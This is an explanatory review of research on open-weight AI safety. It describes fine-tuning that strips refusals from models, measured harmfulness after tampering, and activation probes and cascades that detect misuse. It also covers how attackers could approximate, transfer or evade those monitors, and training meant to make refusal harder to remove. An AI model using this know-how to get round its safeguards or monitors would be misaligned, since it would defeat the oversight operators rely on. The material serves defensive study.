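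The team tampered with every model in nine ways. Eight retrained the model, and one altered its internal representations while it ran. Two of the eight used harmless data, to imitate a developer who weakens the safeguards by accident. An automated search made 40 attempts with different settings for each model and type of tampering, 7,560 in total.

An automated grader then applied StrongREJECT, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects whether the model complied with a harmful request and how specific and convincing its answer was. To measure ability, the team used 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. For each pairing they reported

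the highest StrongREJECT score among attempts that kept at least 90% of the original MMLU-Pro accuracy.

A model that began at 45% therefore had to stay at 40.5% or above for the attempt to count.

All 21 models failed, each scoring above 0.74 within the limit under at least one kind of tampering. Among the undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the worst-case scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. An attacker would not have needed a particular method, because all six kinds of deliberate retraining averaged between 0.76 and 0.84 across the models. Even the harmless data raised the scores, with little loss of ability.

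Tampering removed most of whatever protection safety training gave, as a comparison with base models shows. If safety training changed what a model can do, and not just whether it refuses, a tampered safety-trained model should score well below a tampered base model. The Qwen3 family showed a small difference in that direction, with a worst-case score of 0.85 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.89 for its base version. In the Llama family, the base models scored lower, apparently because the instruction-trained models wrote better answers.

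### Why the limit on lost ability matters

Without the limit, the search would sometimes have selected broken models. Hossain and colleagues found that when they maximised harmfulness alone, one kind of retraining lowered Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. Such a model can still score high on harmfulness because wrong answers can be specific and convincing, so counting it as a success would exaggerate the danger.

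*A Few Steps Further* (2026) includes the same condition in its definition of the attacker's goal. An attack does not succeed if the model produces harmful text but has lost its fluency or usefulness. A defender can therefore succeed either by keeping the refusals in place or by ensuring that removing them ruins the model.

The 10% figure is a judgement call. When Hossain and colleagues allowed a 20% loss, harmfulness rose further, most noticeably in two of the smaller Qwen3 models. An attacker who needs help with one narrow task might accept an even larger loss elsewhere.

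MMLU-Pro is also a proxy for abilities it does not test. The team found that when a model lost at least 10% on it, the model also lost at least 10% on tests of instruction-following, conversation, mathematics and coding in 79% to 89% of cases. This suggests that the limit screens out broadly damaged models. It is weaker evidence that a model that passes has kept every ability an attacker might want, since a skill could decline without affecting general knowledge.

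### Larger models and defended ones

Hossain and colleagues ran a smaller set of trials on two larger models, with 30 attempts for each search. After one kind of deliberate retraining, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for the 8-billion-parameter version, and Llama 3 70B scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for its 8-billion-parameter version. After a second kind, which they tried only on Qwen, the larger version scored 0.88 and the smaller 0.89. They call these results preliminary, but there is no sign in them that size protects a model.

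The five defended versions of Llama 3 8B did little better than the original. A defence called CRL, which reshapes the model's internal representations, reduced the average score after harmless retraining from 0.35 to 0.26. After deliberate tampering, however, the defended and undefended models both averaged 0.85. Another defence, TAR, which trains the model against simulated tampering, lowered the worst-case score by 0.12. But even before tampering, the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended one. Eight percentage points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

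Hossain and colleagues then applied each of seven defences to three models themselves. None of the resulting 21 models both withstood the full range of tampering and stayed useful. Two of the defences cut the Llama models' accuracy from 38–46% to 7–9%, and average harmfulness after deliberate tampering was still at least 0.70.

All of these defences are designed to preserve refusal. The experiments do not show whether a model would be safer if it had never learned the dangerous material.

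### The gap grows with the model

A tampered model of 1 billion parameters and one of 400 billion may comply equally often, but the larger one probably knows more. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, combined the two factors in one number:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy on dangerous subjects × rate of compliance with dangerous requests

The safety gap is the difference between this number for a model without its safeguards and for the same model with them.

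To measure accuracy, the team used nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that are harmless but test knowledge close to what an attacker would need. They recorded which of the four options the model gave the highest probability, so they got an answer even when the model was about to refuse. To measure compliance, they wrote a separate set of open-ended requests about weapons and cyberattacks. They tested Llama 3 models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion.

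On biology, the Llama models' accuracy rose from about 55% in the smallest to about 85% in the largest, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. But removing them raised compliance with dangerous requests from typically fewer than 5% to up to 95%.

The arithmetic shows why the gap widens. A model with 85% accuracy that complies with 5% of requests scores 0.85 × 0.05, or about 0.04. If its compliance rises to 95%, it scores 0.81. With 55% accuracy, the same rise takes a model from 0.03 to 0.52. While the safeguards are in place the two models look almost equally harmless, and the extra knowledge of the larger one shows only after someone removes them. Dombrowski and colleagues found this pattern in both families. For most of the original Llama models the score stayed below 0.05 whatever their size, so a developer who tested only those versions would have seen no increase in risk from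 one size to the next. (Llama 3.3 70B was an exception, because it complied more often to begin with.)

The trend is more informative than the absolute numbers, because a model that guessed at random among the four options and complied with every request would still score 0.25. The multiplication also assumes that a model answers dangerous requests as well as it answers harmless questions on the same subjects. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure overstates the danger if models answer the dangerous requests less well.

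### OpenAI's attack on its own model

A well-funded attacker might do more than remove refusals. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to find out what such an attacker could do with gpt-oss-120b before releasing its weights in August 2025. The hypothetical attacker had technical expertise, strong training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

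The team first trained the model to stop refusing. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly 0%, while its scores on general benchmarks held up. They then trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. They compared these with three open-weight models from other developers and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" threshold for dangerous capability. A model reaches that threshold in biology if it can give novices meaningful help towards creating known biological threats.

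Removing refusals made a difference in biology but not in cybersecurity. On a set of long-form questions about biological threats, the original gpt-oss scored zero because it always refused, while the altered version beat a rough expert baseline of 20%. The altered version was still worse than experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. The original model had never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so removing refusals could not improve its results there. Extra training raised its score on professional-level challenges, but the gain was within the margin of error. In simulated networks, every model failed every exercise unless it received hints.

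Suppressing refusal raises measured capability only where the model had been refusing tasks it could do. In cybersecurity, lack of skill limited the model. It managed its time badly, misused its tools and stopped too early. In biology, Wallace and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to the lack of refusals and partly to new ability, including better use of web search. Their test therefore estimates both what the model could already do and what an attacker could add to it once refusal is suppressed.

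OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the altered versions did not reach "High" capability, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Wallace and colleagues also found that on most biology tests at least one existing open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. They had not retrained the other models, so those models' worst-case scores may have been higher. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. However, Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could together push open models to a dangerous level, even if each one adds little.

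The paper lists several reasons a real attacker might do better. The researchers used simple tools and a fairly small training set that did not cover some relevant skills, and they did not try to restore the hazardous biology that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

METR (2025), an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, six of which it considered highly urgent. It judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six and partly addressed the other, which asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as "High". OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not disclose them. Outsiders can therefore check how the altered model performed, but not how close it came to those thresholds.

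### Has anyone repeated the test?

At least one developer, the American AI company Thinking Machines, has done something similar in 2026. It released Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters, on 15 July. The safety evaluations in its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) include variants with refusal suppressed, which the company used to estimate the model's underlying capability. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains that it fine-tuned Inkling and a smaller sibling to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber tasks. The variants offered no help beyond what existing open-weight models could provide. The company concludes that refusal "cannot be treated as a durable safeguard" in a model with published weights.

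This account is shorter than OpenAI's. It gives a verdict but no scores for the altered variants, and it describes training them to comply but no further training in biology or hacking. It is therefore better evidence of what Inkling can do without refusals than of what a determined attacker could turn it into.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published a policy on 3 December 2026 that requires it to test models before releasing their weights. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu, 2026) reports that DeepSeek will test these models without the guardrails of its hosted service. Such tests could still leave the model's own refusals in place.

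### Stripped models in a terrorism benchmark

Outsiders also make these variants. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with refusals removed have appeared since the model's release.

*Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026), an article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, reports a trial that included two publicly available models of this kind. The trial was the pilot of the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, which Hadley's organisation, Tech Against Terrorism, built to measure whether models help with terrorist activity. Tech Against Terrorism graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed. Each prompt was a single text request, with no second attempt if the model refused.

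Across the whole sample, the models fully refused in 57% of responses. In another 15%, they warned that the request was dangerous but still supplied the content. The two stripped models complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

The pilot covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse the organisation had identified, and two stripped models are too few to represent the hundreds in circulation. Compliance also doesn't show whether an answer was correct, and Hadley likewise notes that confident nonsense gives an attacker no advantage. The pilot adds to the laboratory studies by showing that outsiders without a developer's resources had removed nearly all refusals from models that anyone could download.

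Hadley calls for developers to try to remove their own models' safeguards before release and publish the results, and says the organisation knows of no major open-weight release that has published such a test. This overlooks the test OpenAI published for gpt-oss in August 2025. The criticism is more accurate for the rest of the industry.

### Are the largest models harder to strip?

All this could matter less if refusal became harder to remove from the models attackers most want to use, or if removing it did more damage to those models. Hadley concedes that removal gets harder as models get larger, and that at the frontier its results are uncertain and it often makes the model worse.

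The measurements mostly point the other way. In the study by Dombrowski and colleagues, one method of removing safeguards hardly affected the quality of answers to trivia questions. Retraining lowered it, typically by 10 to 30 percentage points, but the loss was smaller in larger Llama models. OpenAI kept general performance intact when removing safeguards from gpt-oss-120b, which has 117 billion parameters. Hadley also cites work that suppressed specific refusals in Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) found that removal had not become uniformly harder in newer models. Average changes in capability across 42 altered models ranged from a loss of 4.2 percentage points to a gain of 0.9.

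There are fewer studies of the largest models, and some of the best evidence comes from developers, who know their own models and have excellent training systems. OpenAI's success with gpt-oss therefore does not show that an outsider could do as well. Larger models also cost more to run once they have been stripped of refusal. Even when compressed, Inkling needs at least 600 gigabytes of memory on specialised processors, far more than a home computer has. Hadley considers this a logistical problem that would disappear once someone offered a stripped model as an online service.

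The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users will lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards. But they don't need the skill if someone else has already published an altered copy of the model. How hard removal is for a typical attacker may therefore matter less than how hard it is for the most skilled attacker willing to share the result.

Damage to ability is the more serious part of the objection, because common tests could miss it. Dombrowski and colleagues saw no loss on multiple-choice questions in the same retrained models whose written answers had deteriorated. Long tasks could magnify a small loss. If a model must get all 50 steps of a task right and succeeds at each step 99% of the time, it finishes the task 61% of the time. If tampering reduces the rate per step to 98%, a change that would be hard to see in a short test, the model finishes only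 36% of the time. For attackers who want an AI agent to carry out a whole operation, a model stripped of refusals may be noticeably worse than the original would have been without them. But a model that finishes 36% of the time is still far more helpful to an attacker than one that refuses, and the attacker can try again.

### What a tampering test can and cannot show

An attacker needs only one method that works. The quantity of interest is therefore the greatest harm that any method within the attacker's means could achieve. Testers can try only some methods, so

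greatest harm found in the test ≤ greatest harm achievable

The test result is a lower bound on the score an attacker can reach, so more searching can raise it but not lower it. When Hossain and colleagues obtained a score of 0.85 from a model, they showed that an attacker could reach at least 0.85. A score of 0.10 would have shown only that their own attempts had failed. Ordinary tests, which leave the model unaltered, give a much looser bound. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore treats tests under adversarial fine-tuning as a necessary step before an open release.

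One of Hossain and colleagues' experiments shows how misleading a low score can be. They tuned a defence called Booster against a deliberately weakened form of tampering that used little training and very little harmful data. On Qwen3-8B, Booster reduced the score after tampering from 0.56 to 0.07. Under full-strength tampering, every defended model in that experiment, including this one, scored at least 0.82.

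A run of failed attempts isn't a reliable statistical sample of what attackers will do, because attackers don't choose their methods at random. They read the literature, concentrate on whatever has worked before and share what they learn. If 40 independent, random attempts all failed, a statistician could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 7% of such attempts would succeed. But even if only one attempt in a thousand would succeed, that is enough for an attacker who knows which one it is.

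The lower bound also applies to the score, which is not the same as harm. StrongREJECT rewards convincing answers, so a model could score 0.85 and still give instructions that don't work. The best of 40 noisy results is also likely to be slightly high by chance, which may inflate individual figures, though hardly enough to explain high scores in all 21 models. Learning more about how much real-world harm a given score represents requires tests of actual tasks, like those of Wallace and colleagues.

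Those tests support a more ambitious claim about the upper limit of how dangerous an attacker could make the model. If OpenAI, with its own training methods and a large budget, could not make gpt-oss dangerous, an attacker with weaker methods and less money probably could not either. This assumes that the testers were at least as capable as the attackers and tried as hard, which running the test cannot prove. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists rigorously estimating worst-case behaviour under realistic tampering as an unsolved problem.

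The assumption also weakens with time. OpenAI tested gpt-oss against the attackers it could imagine in the summer of 2025, using the training methods and tools then available. As those methods improve, a later attacker may get more capability out of the same published weights than OpenAI could.

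## Can a detector that reads activations be trusted if the attacker knows it?

An operator who hosts a model can back up its refusals with a probe on every conversation. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports that activations associated with harm can persist after an attack succeeds, so the probe may still work when refusal has failed. How far the operator can rely on the probe depends on how many mistakes it makes in ordinary use and how much an attacker can learn about it.

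### From activations to an alarm

The simplest probe is linear. It takes the dot product of an activation and a list of learned weights, and adds a constant:

score = w · x + b

Here x is the activation, w is the list of weights and b is the constant. Developers run the model on texts labelled harmful or harmless, record the activations, and adjust w and b until the harmful texts score high and the harmless ones low. They then choose a threshold above which the probe flags a text. A lower threshold catches more harmful texts but also flags more harmless ones.

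A linear probe produces one score per token, so it needs a rule, called pooling, for combining the scores across a text. Suppose the threshold is 0 and a harmful request contains ten tokens that score 5 and ten that score −1. The average is 2, so the probe flags the request. If the same request is in a document with 980 other tokens that score −1, the average drops to −0.94 and the probe misses it.

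Using the highest score instead of the average solves that problem but causes more false alarms on long texts. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, a harmless text of 900,000 tokens has about a 59% chance of setting off the alarm, assuming that the tokens behave independently. One compromise is to average over short windows of perhaps ten tokens and take the highest of those averages. A single stray token then rarely sets off the alarm, while a short harmful passage still scores high.

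### Google's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind ran into this problem when it built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash with inputs of up to about a million tokens. Training on long inputs takes a lot of compute, so the team trained most of its probes on short ones and checked whether they also worked on long ones.

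The team compared simple averaging with several alternatives. One was the attention probe, which learns a weight for each token and computes a weighted average. The table shows some of the results. "Rewritten attacks" are harmful requests that another AI model reworded to make them harder to detect.

| Detector | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
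|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, highest tokens only | 1.9% | 44.0% | 8.4% | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token window | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% |

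Averaging failed almost completely on long attacks, and learned weights helped only a little. Using the highest-scoring tokens caught every long attack in the test but also flagged 44% of ordinary long prompts. The windowed probe avoided both problems, and the team selected it for further experiments. Training on long inputs also worked, but it required 22 times the resources.

No detector was best at everything. The windowed probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation, about twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash did. These rates depend partly on the thresholds, which the team set by giving false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of missed attacks. A service facing a more serious danger could choose a lower threshold and accept more false alarms.

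The findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini, but the paper acknowledges that its techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks", meaning attacks that adjust to the defence. It also cites research arguing that such a reduction may be impossible. The windowed probe missed 42.5% of rewritten attacks, and it may miss more from adaptive attackers, because the model that rewrote those requests got no feedback from the probe.

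### False alarms at scale

A false-alarm rate of 0.7% sounds low, but almost all traffic is harmless. Suppose a service receives 10 million short prompts a day and one in 10,000 is an attack. With the windowed probe's error rates, the day looks like this:

- attacks caught: 1,000 × 91.4% ≈ 914
- false alarms: 9,999,000 × 0.7% ≈ 70,000

Only about one alarm in 78 comes from a harmful request. If every alarm blocked a reply, the service would refuse 70,000 harmless requests to stop 914 harmful ones.

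Operators therefore often use a cascade, in which a probe that needs little compute screens everything and a classifier that needs more compute rechecks the small share the probe flags. If the classifier cleared 99% of the false alarms and confirmed 95% of the real ones, about 700 false alarms and 868 real ones would remain, so more than half of the final alarms would be real. These figures depend on the two detectors making unrelated mistakes, but a harmless question about malware is probably hard for both to classify.

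Google's cascade uses two thresholds. The probe clears prompts that score below the lower one and flags prompts that score above the upper one, and a Gemini model judges those in between. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or Gemini alone, although the margins of error were wide. The best combination with Gemini 2.5 Flash cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every prompt.

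### Anthropic's two-stage system

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a cascade that protects Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its first stage is a linear probe that reads activations from all layers while the model writes its reply. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier built from a smaller Claude model reads the exchange as well. The final score combines the two:

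final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe was hard to train because the labels apply to whole exchanges, while the probe has to judge a reply as it appears. Two conversations can start with the same harmless paragraph and only one turn harmful. Ordinary training would then push that paragraph's estimated probability of harm towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave the most weight to the tokens with the highest harm scores, so the probe could rate the opening as harmless without a penalty. They also averaged scores over 16 tokens so that one odd token couldn't trigger an alarm. Both changes reduced the share of attacks that got through.

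On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attack tests, combining the probe with the text classifier worked better than combining two text classifiers. The probe's and classifier's scores were also less closely correlated than those of the two text classifiers, so a probe evidently picks up some things that a text classifier misses, and vice versa. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did.

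Anthropic ran the system on real traffic for a month without letting it block anything. The probe passed 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05%. Some of those flags were presumably correct, so the false-alarm rate was at most about 0.05%. On the imaginary service with 10 million daily prompts, that is at most about 5,000 false alarms a day. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% to computation.

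Human testers then spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the system, in about 198,000 attempts. They looked for a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight dangerous questions. Anthropic counted a strategy as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of them, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The testers found one such vulnerability, after 30 hours, but no strategy that worked on all eight questions.

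This is a strong result, but one discovery is too few to rank the system precisely. The previous generation of classifiers had 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts, a rate that would produce between three and four in 198,000. Even at that rate, chance alone would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The testers' skill also matters. Expert testers outside the bounty programme did find universal strategies against an earlier two-stage version, which had no probe, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

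### Failures that need no attacker

Probes also make mistakes when nobody is trying to mislead them. Some learn to recognise dangerous subjects instead of harmful requests. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, trained simple probes on five models using a broad mix of harmful and harmless prompts, then tested them on 70 pairs of prompts with the same topic and similar wording. In each pair, one prompt asked for harmful help and the other for help with legitimate work. For example, requests to deploy malware and to analyse it after a break-in share much of the same vocabulary.

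Schwarz measured the probes with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing would give 0.5. The probes scored at least 0.996 on the broad mix but only 0.70 to 0.86 on the pairs. With their original thresholds, they caught 94% to 100% of the harmful prompts but wrongly blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. Even with new thresholds, the average of the two error rates, harmful prompts missed and harmless prompts blocked, was 23% to 33%.

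The training data seems to be largely the cause. When Schwarz trained probes directly on matched pairs, they recovered the distinction in all three models he tried. He had trained his original probes on only 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. Google trained its probes on harmless security questions that resemble attacks, and the windowed probe flagged only 6.7% of such questions in the short-prompt test. But better data can't remove the problem entirely, because a security professional and a criminal may send the same words, and a probe that reads only those words will give both the same score.

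A probe can also respond to the form of a prompt. People trying to get around a model's safeguards often put their request inside a stock template, known as a jailbreak. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) put harmless requests inside such a template to see what their detectors were measuring. The detectors flagged all 100 harmless requests on two transformers and at both sites examined in a third model, which mixes attention with another design. They also flagged every harmful request in the template, so they would have looked perfect in an ordinary test.

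Adding harmless templated requests to the training data reduced the false alarms to zero on both transformers and at one site in the mixed model. At the other site, the detector still flagged every harmless templated request. Bosco and Srinivasan conclude that a linear probe can't separate these requests from attacks there, whatever its training data. These results show why a test set needs harmless prompts with the same outward form as the attacks.

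Changing the model can also cause a detector to make errors. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two small models, then altered the models without updating the probes. Quantisation, which stores weights with fewer digits to save memory, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only about 2% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the technique. Probes for private information degraded most, and probes that separated safe from unsafe prompts in a test of refusal degraded least.

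The information was usually still there but had moved to a different direction. In follow-up tests, Duan repaired all 111 probes that needed it by realigning the new activations with the old ones, without any labelled examples. Companies that let customers fine-tune hosted models should therefore recheck the probe on each customer's version, where a failure could otherwise go unnoticed.

Numerical settings had little direct effect on probe verdicts in tests by Khatri (2026). Computers round numbers, and the rounding can depend on how many requests a processor handles at once. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri tested 768 probes on three models under different settings. When a probe read the same prompt twice, 0.076% of its verdicts changed. By the twentieth token of the reply, 2.8% changed, mostly because the reply itself was different. A tiny rounding difference can change which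 of two almost equally likely words the model chooses, which alters the text that follows. Where the sampled words matched, about 0.15% of verdicts changed.

These probes classified film reviews and spam, which is easier than detecting misuse, so safety probes may be less stable. Khatri also found that most of the changes did not show up in overall accuracy, because about as many verdicts switched one way as the other. An operator who wants to reproduce an alarm should save the generated text as well as the prompt.

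### What an outsider can study

Detectors that read activations can fail when an attacker can optimise against them. How easily they fail depends on what the attacker can copy, which differs between three kinds of deployment.

An attacker has the least to work with when the probe is secret and the model is private and hosted, as in the Gemini and Claude results. The attacker has to make every attempt on the operator's own service, and learns mainly from blocked replies, which show that the detector fired. If the operator logs the alarm silently instead, the attacker learns nothing from it, but the harmful answer goes out before anyone reviews it, which an operator may accept for spam but not for weapons.

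A hosted model built on public weights is more exposed, because an outsider can train a probe on the public model's activations. Even if the operator's probe is secret, it probably relies on much the same features, since both probes learn to make the same distinction.

Even a model related to the hosted one can be informative. A probe's weights normally don't work in another model. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) moved ordinary probes between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and the probes did no better than chance. They then described each activation by its angles to the activations of several hundred fixed example texts, called anchors. If one model's activation space is a rotated copy of the other's, these angles are the same in both, so a probe that reads them can work in both models even if their activations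 differ in length.

For safety monitoring, these portable probes kept an average of 85% of their advantage over chance when moved between six models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.86 on one dataset and from 0.88 to 0.84 on the other. On three models outside those families, AUROC ranged from 0.58, barely better than guessing, to 0.88, though the lowest figures are uncertain because those models produced few unsafe replies. Transfer is therefore possible but unreliable, and an outsider without access to the hosted model's activations couldn't easily check whether it had worked.

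Bakker and Louizos present portability as a benefit for operators, who could develop a monitor on one model and reuse it on the next. A similar detector is useful to an attacker only if it makes the same mistakes as the original. Two detectors can agree on 95% of texts and disagree on exactly the ones that would evade the original. Duan's results suggest that private fine-tuning may increase this disagreement. The repair that worked for Duan would be hard for an outsider to carry out because it requires activations from the changed model.

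When a developer releases a probe with an open-weight model, anyone who wants harmful help can run the model without the probe. The probe may still be useful to a company that hosts the model and wants to detect misuse by its customers. But if the company uses the published probe unchanged, those customers can study an exact copy. The company would do better to train its own probe, using the published one as a starting point.

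### Can a secret probe serve as a key?

Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule security engineers have for such situations, is that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except a secret key. Attackers can learn a system's design from staff, papers or repeated experiments, and the design is hard to replace, whereas the owner can change a small, random key in seconds.

An operator can hide and replace a probe's weights, as they can a cryptographic key, but the weights aren't random, so guessing one set can help an attacker guess another. Training fits the weights to whatever separates harmful from harmless texts in that model, and an outsider training a substitute probe would fit it to similar differences. A good substitute may therefore reveal a lot about the original.

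In *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026) try to give a detector a secret key, a random direction in the activation space. They fine-tune the model so that its activations point along this direction when a reply breaks the rules, and away from it otherwise. The detector measures the angle between the activations and the direction. An attacker's guess at the key would be of little use, because random directions in a large space are almost at right angles to each other (with 5,120 dimensions, their cosine similarity is typically around 0.014). The attacker also can't read the direction off the public model, because it exists only in the operator's modified version.

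The team gave its simulated attackers full knowledge of the method, the public model and unlimited practice detectors with other keys. With every detector set to a 1% false-alarm rate, these attackers evaded unkeyed detectors at least 79% of the time. The keyed detector more than halved that rate. The team treated the unkeyed detectors as public, so attackers could copy them exactly. Attackers would probably evade a private probe less often.

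The key didn't make the detector reliable, though, because hiding a detector's blind spots from an attacker doesn't remove them. Attackers who ignored the detector still went undetected in 34% to 68% of their successful attacks, depending on the type. That was better than the alternatives on three of the four types, but it would be a poor basis for protecting anything dangerous.

The protection also ends if the key leaks. *SPRINT* (2025), which applies a similar idea to tracing which AI system made an image, claims security only as long as the attacker does not know the secret. A language model's operator could choose a new key after a leak, but would have to fine-tune the model again to match it.

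Ordinary probes are easier to replace regularly, or rotate. Google trained 100 versions of each of its designs from different random starting points, so producing another takes little compute. But rotation only helps if the new probe catches texts that escaped the old one. If 90% of those texts also escape the new probe, an attacker loses only a tenth of their working texts at each change. Average error rates don't measure this overlap. Aremu and colleagues found that attacks prepared against one random key did not reliably work against others. This supports rotating keys more than it supports rotating similarly trained probes.

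Detectors in an ensemble may also share mistakes. Anthropic's pairing of a probe with a text classifier is promising because the two have different inputs and their scores are less correlated. It would be particularly useful for a hosted model with public weights, where an outsider can approximate the probe but has no copy of a privately trained classifier. However, the lower correlation was observed on past attacks, and an attacker who targets both detectors would look for inputs that fool both. Many operators also use openly available classifiers, which an attacker can download.

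Hiding a probe is still useful under Kerckhoffs's rule because it forces attackers to work harder and to make more of their attempts where the operator can watch, which gives other controls a chance to stop them. But the rule also means the operator should know how much protection would remain if the secret got out. One way to measure this is to test the probe twice, first with attackers who can only send queries and then with attackers who have the probe itself. Anthropic made a related point about its early work on low-compute probes in 2025, when it advised adaptive red-teaming before relying on its own performance figures. If a probe caught 95% of attacks in the first test and 20% in the second, most of its protection would depend on secrecy, and the operator would need another safeguard ready in case the probe leaked.

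## Can refusal be spread through a model so that no single part is decisive?

A probe protects a model only while an operator is running the probe. Once the weights are public, the main safeguard left inside the model is its refusal mechanism, which an attacker can defeat by disabling any one necessary part. In 2026, several research groups tried to train models whose refusal does not depend on any single part.

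Engineers call this redundancy. A pilot can still steer an airliner after one hydraulic system fails, because another can move the control surfaces. Redundancy works only if each spare can do the job without the failed part and no single event can destroy them all. If the pipes of every system run through the same section of the tail, one piece of debris can cut them all.

A toy example shows how redundancy would make refusal harder to remove. Suppose each neuron adds to a refusal score, and the model refuses when the score is above 5. In model A, one neuron contributes 9.1 and nine others contribute 0.1 each. In model B, a hundred neurons contribute 0.1 each. Both scores are 10, but an attacker can stop model A from refusing by removing the neuron that contributes 9.1, and has to remove 50 neurons to stop model B.

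The sum of the squared contributions measures this concentration. It is 82.9 for model A and 1 for model B. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Neuron of Failure*, use a similar simplified model to show that

loss of refusal score from removing any K neurons ≤ √(K × sum of squared contributions)

Removing ten neurons from model B can therefore lower its score by at most about 3.2, so it still refuses. A defender can make refusal harder to remove neuron by neuron by reducing the sum of squares without lowering the total.

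### Distributed safety alignment

Xie and colleagues call their training method distributed safety alignment. It starts by finding the neurons on which refusal currently depends. The team gives the model harmful requests paired with refusals and scores each neuron much as Orgad and colleagues scored weights. With a for the neuron's activation and L for the loss on the refusal, the score is the average of

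max(0, −a × ∂L/∂a)

over the examples and their tokens. A high score means that suppressing the neuron should make refusal less likely, and a neuron that works against refusal scores zero. The team ranks the neurons of all layers in one list and selects the top 8,000.

It then retrains the model with those 8,000 neurons fixed at zero, so the model has to learn to refuse without them. This alone could leave refusal concentrated in a few other neurons. To prevent that, the training also uses dropout, which switches off a random 15% of the remaining neurons for each token and scales up the rest to keep the average signal unchanged.

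Dropout makes the refusal score fluctuate, with a variance of

0.15 / 0.85 × sum of squared contributions

That is about 14.6 for toy model A and 0.18 for toy model B. Model A's score would often fall below the threshold during training, but model B's almost never would, so training favours models like B.

The last ingredient is a joint loss:

total loss = loss on refusals + 0.5 × loss on ordinary answers

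The second term keeps the model useful. Retraining Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 harmful prompts and some harmless ones took less than 15 minutes. The team then removed the mask and the dropout, so the finished model runs with all its neurons, including the original 8,000.

### Results on 313 harmful prompts

The simulated attacker examined each finished model from scratch and removed the roughly 3,700 neurons that seemed most related to safety. In the hardest test, the attacker combined two ways of choosing neurons. An automated classifier then classified the models' replies to 313 harmful prompts, and human experts reviewed the classifications.

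Xie and colleagues compared their method with ordinary safety training and with SafeNeuron, which Wang and colleagues published earlier in 2026. SafeNeuron freezes the weights of the safety neurons it finds and trains the rest of the model to develop further safe responses. However, the frozen neurons stay active during training, so the model can keep relying on them.

| Model | Harmful replies, original | After ordinary safety training | After SafeNeuron | After distributed safety alignment |
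|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 279 | 245 | 183 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 270 | 255 | 56 | 18 |
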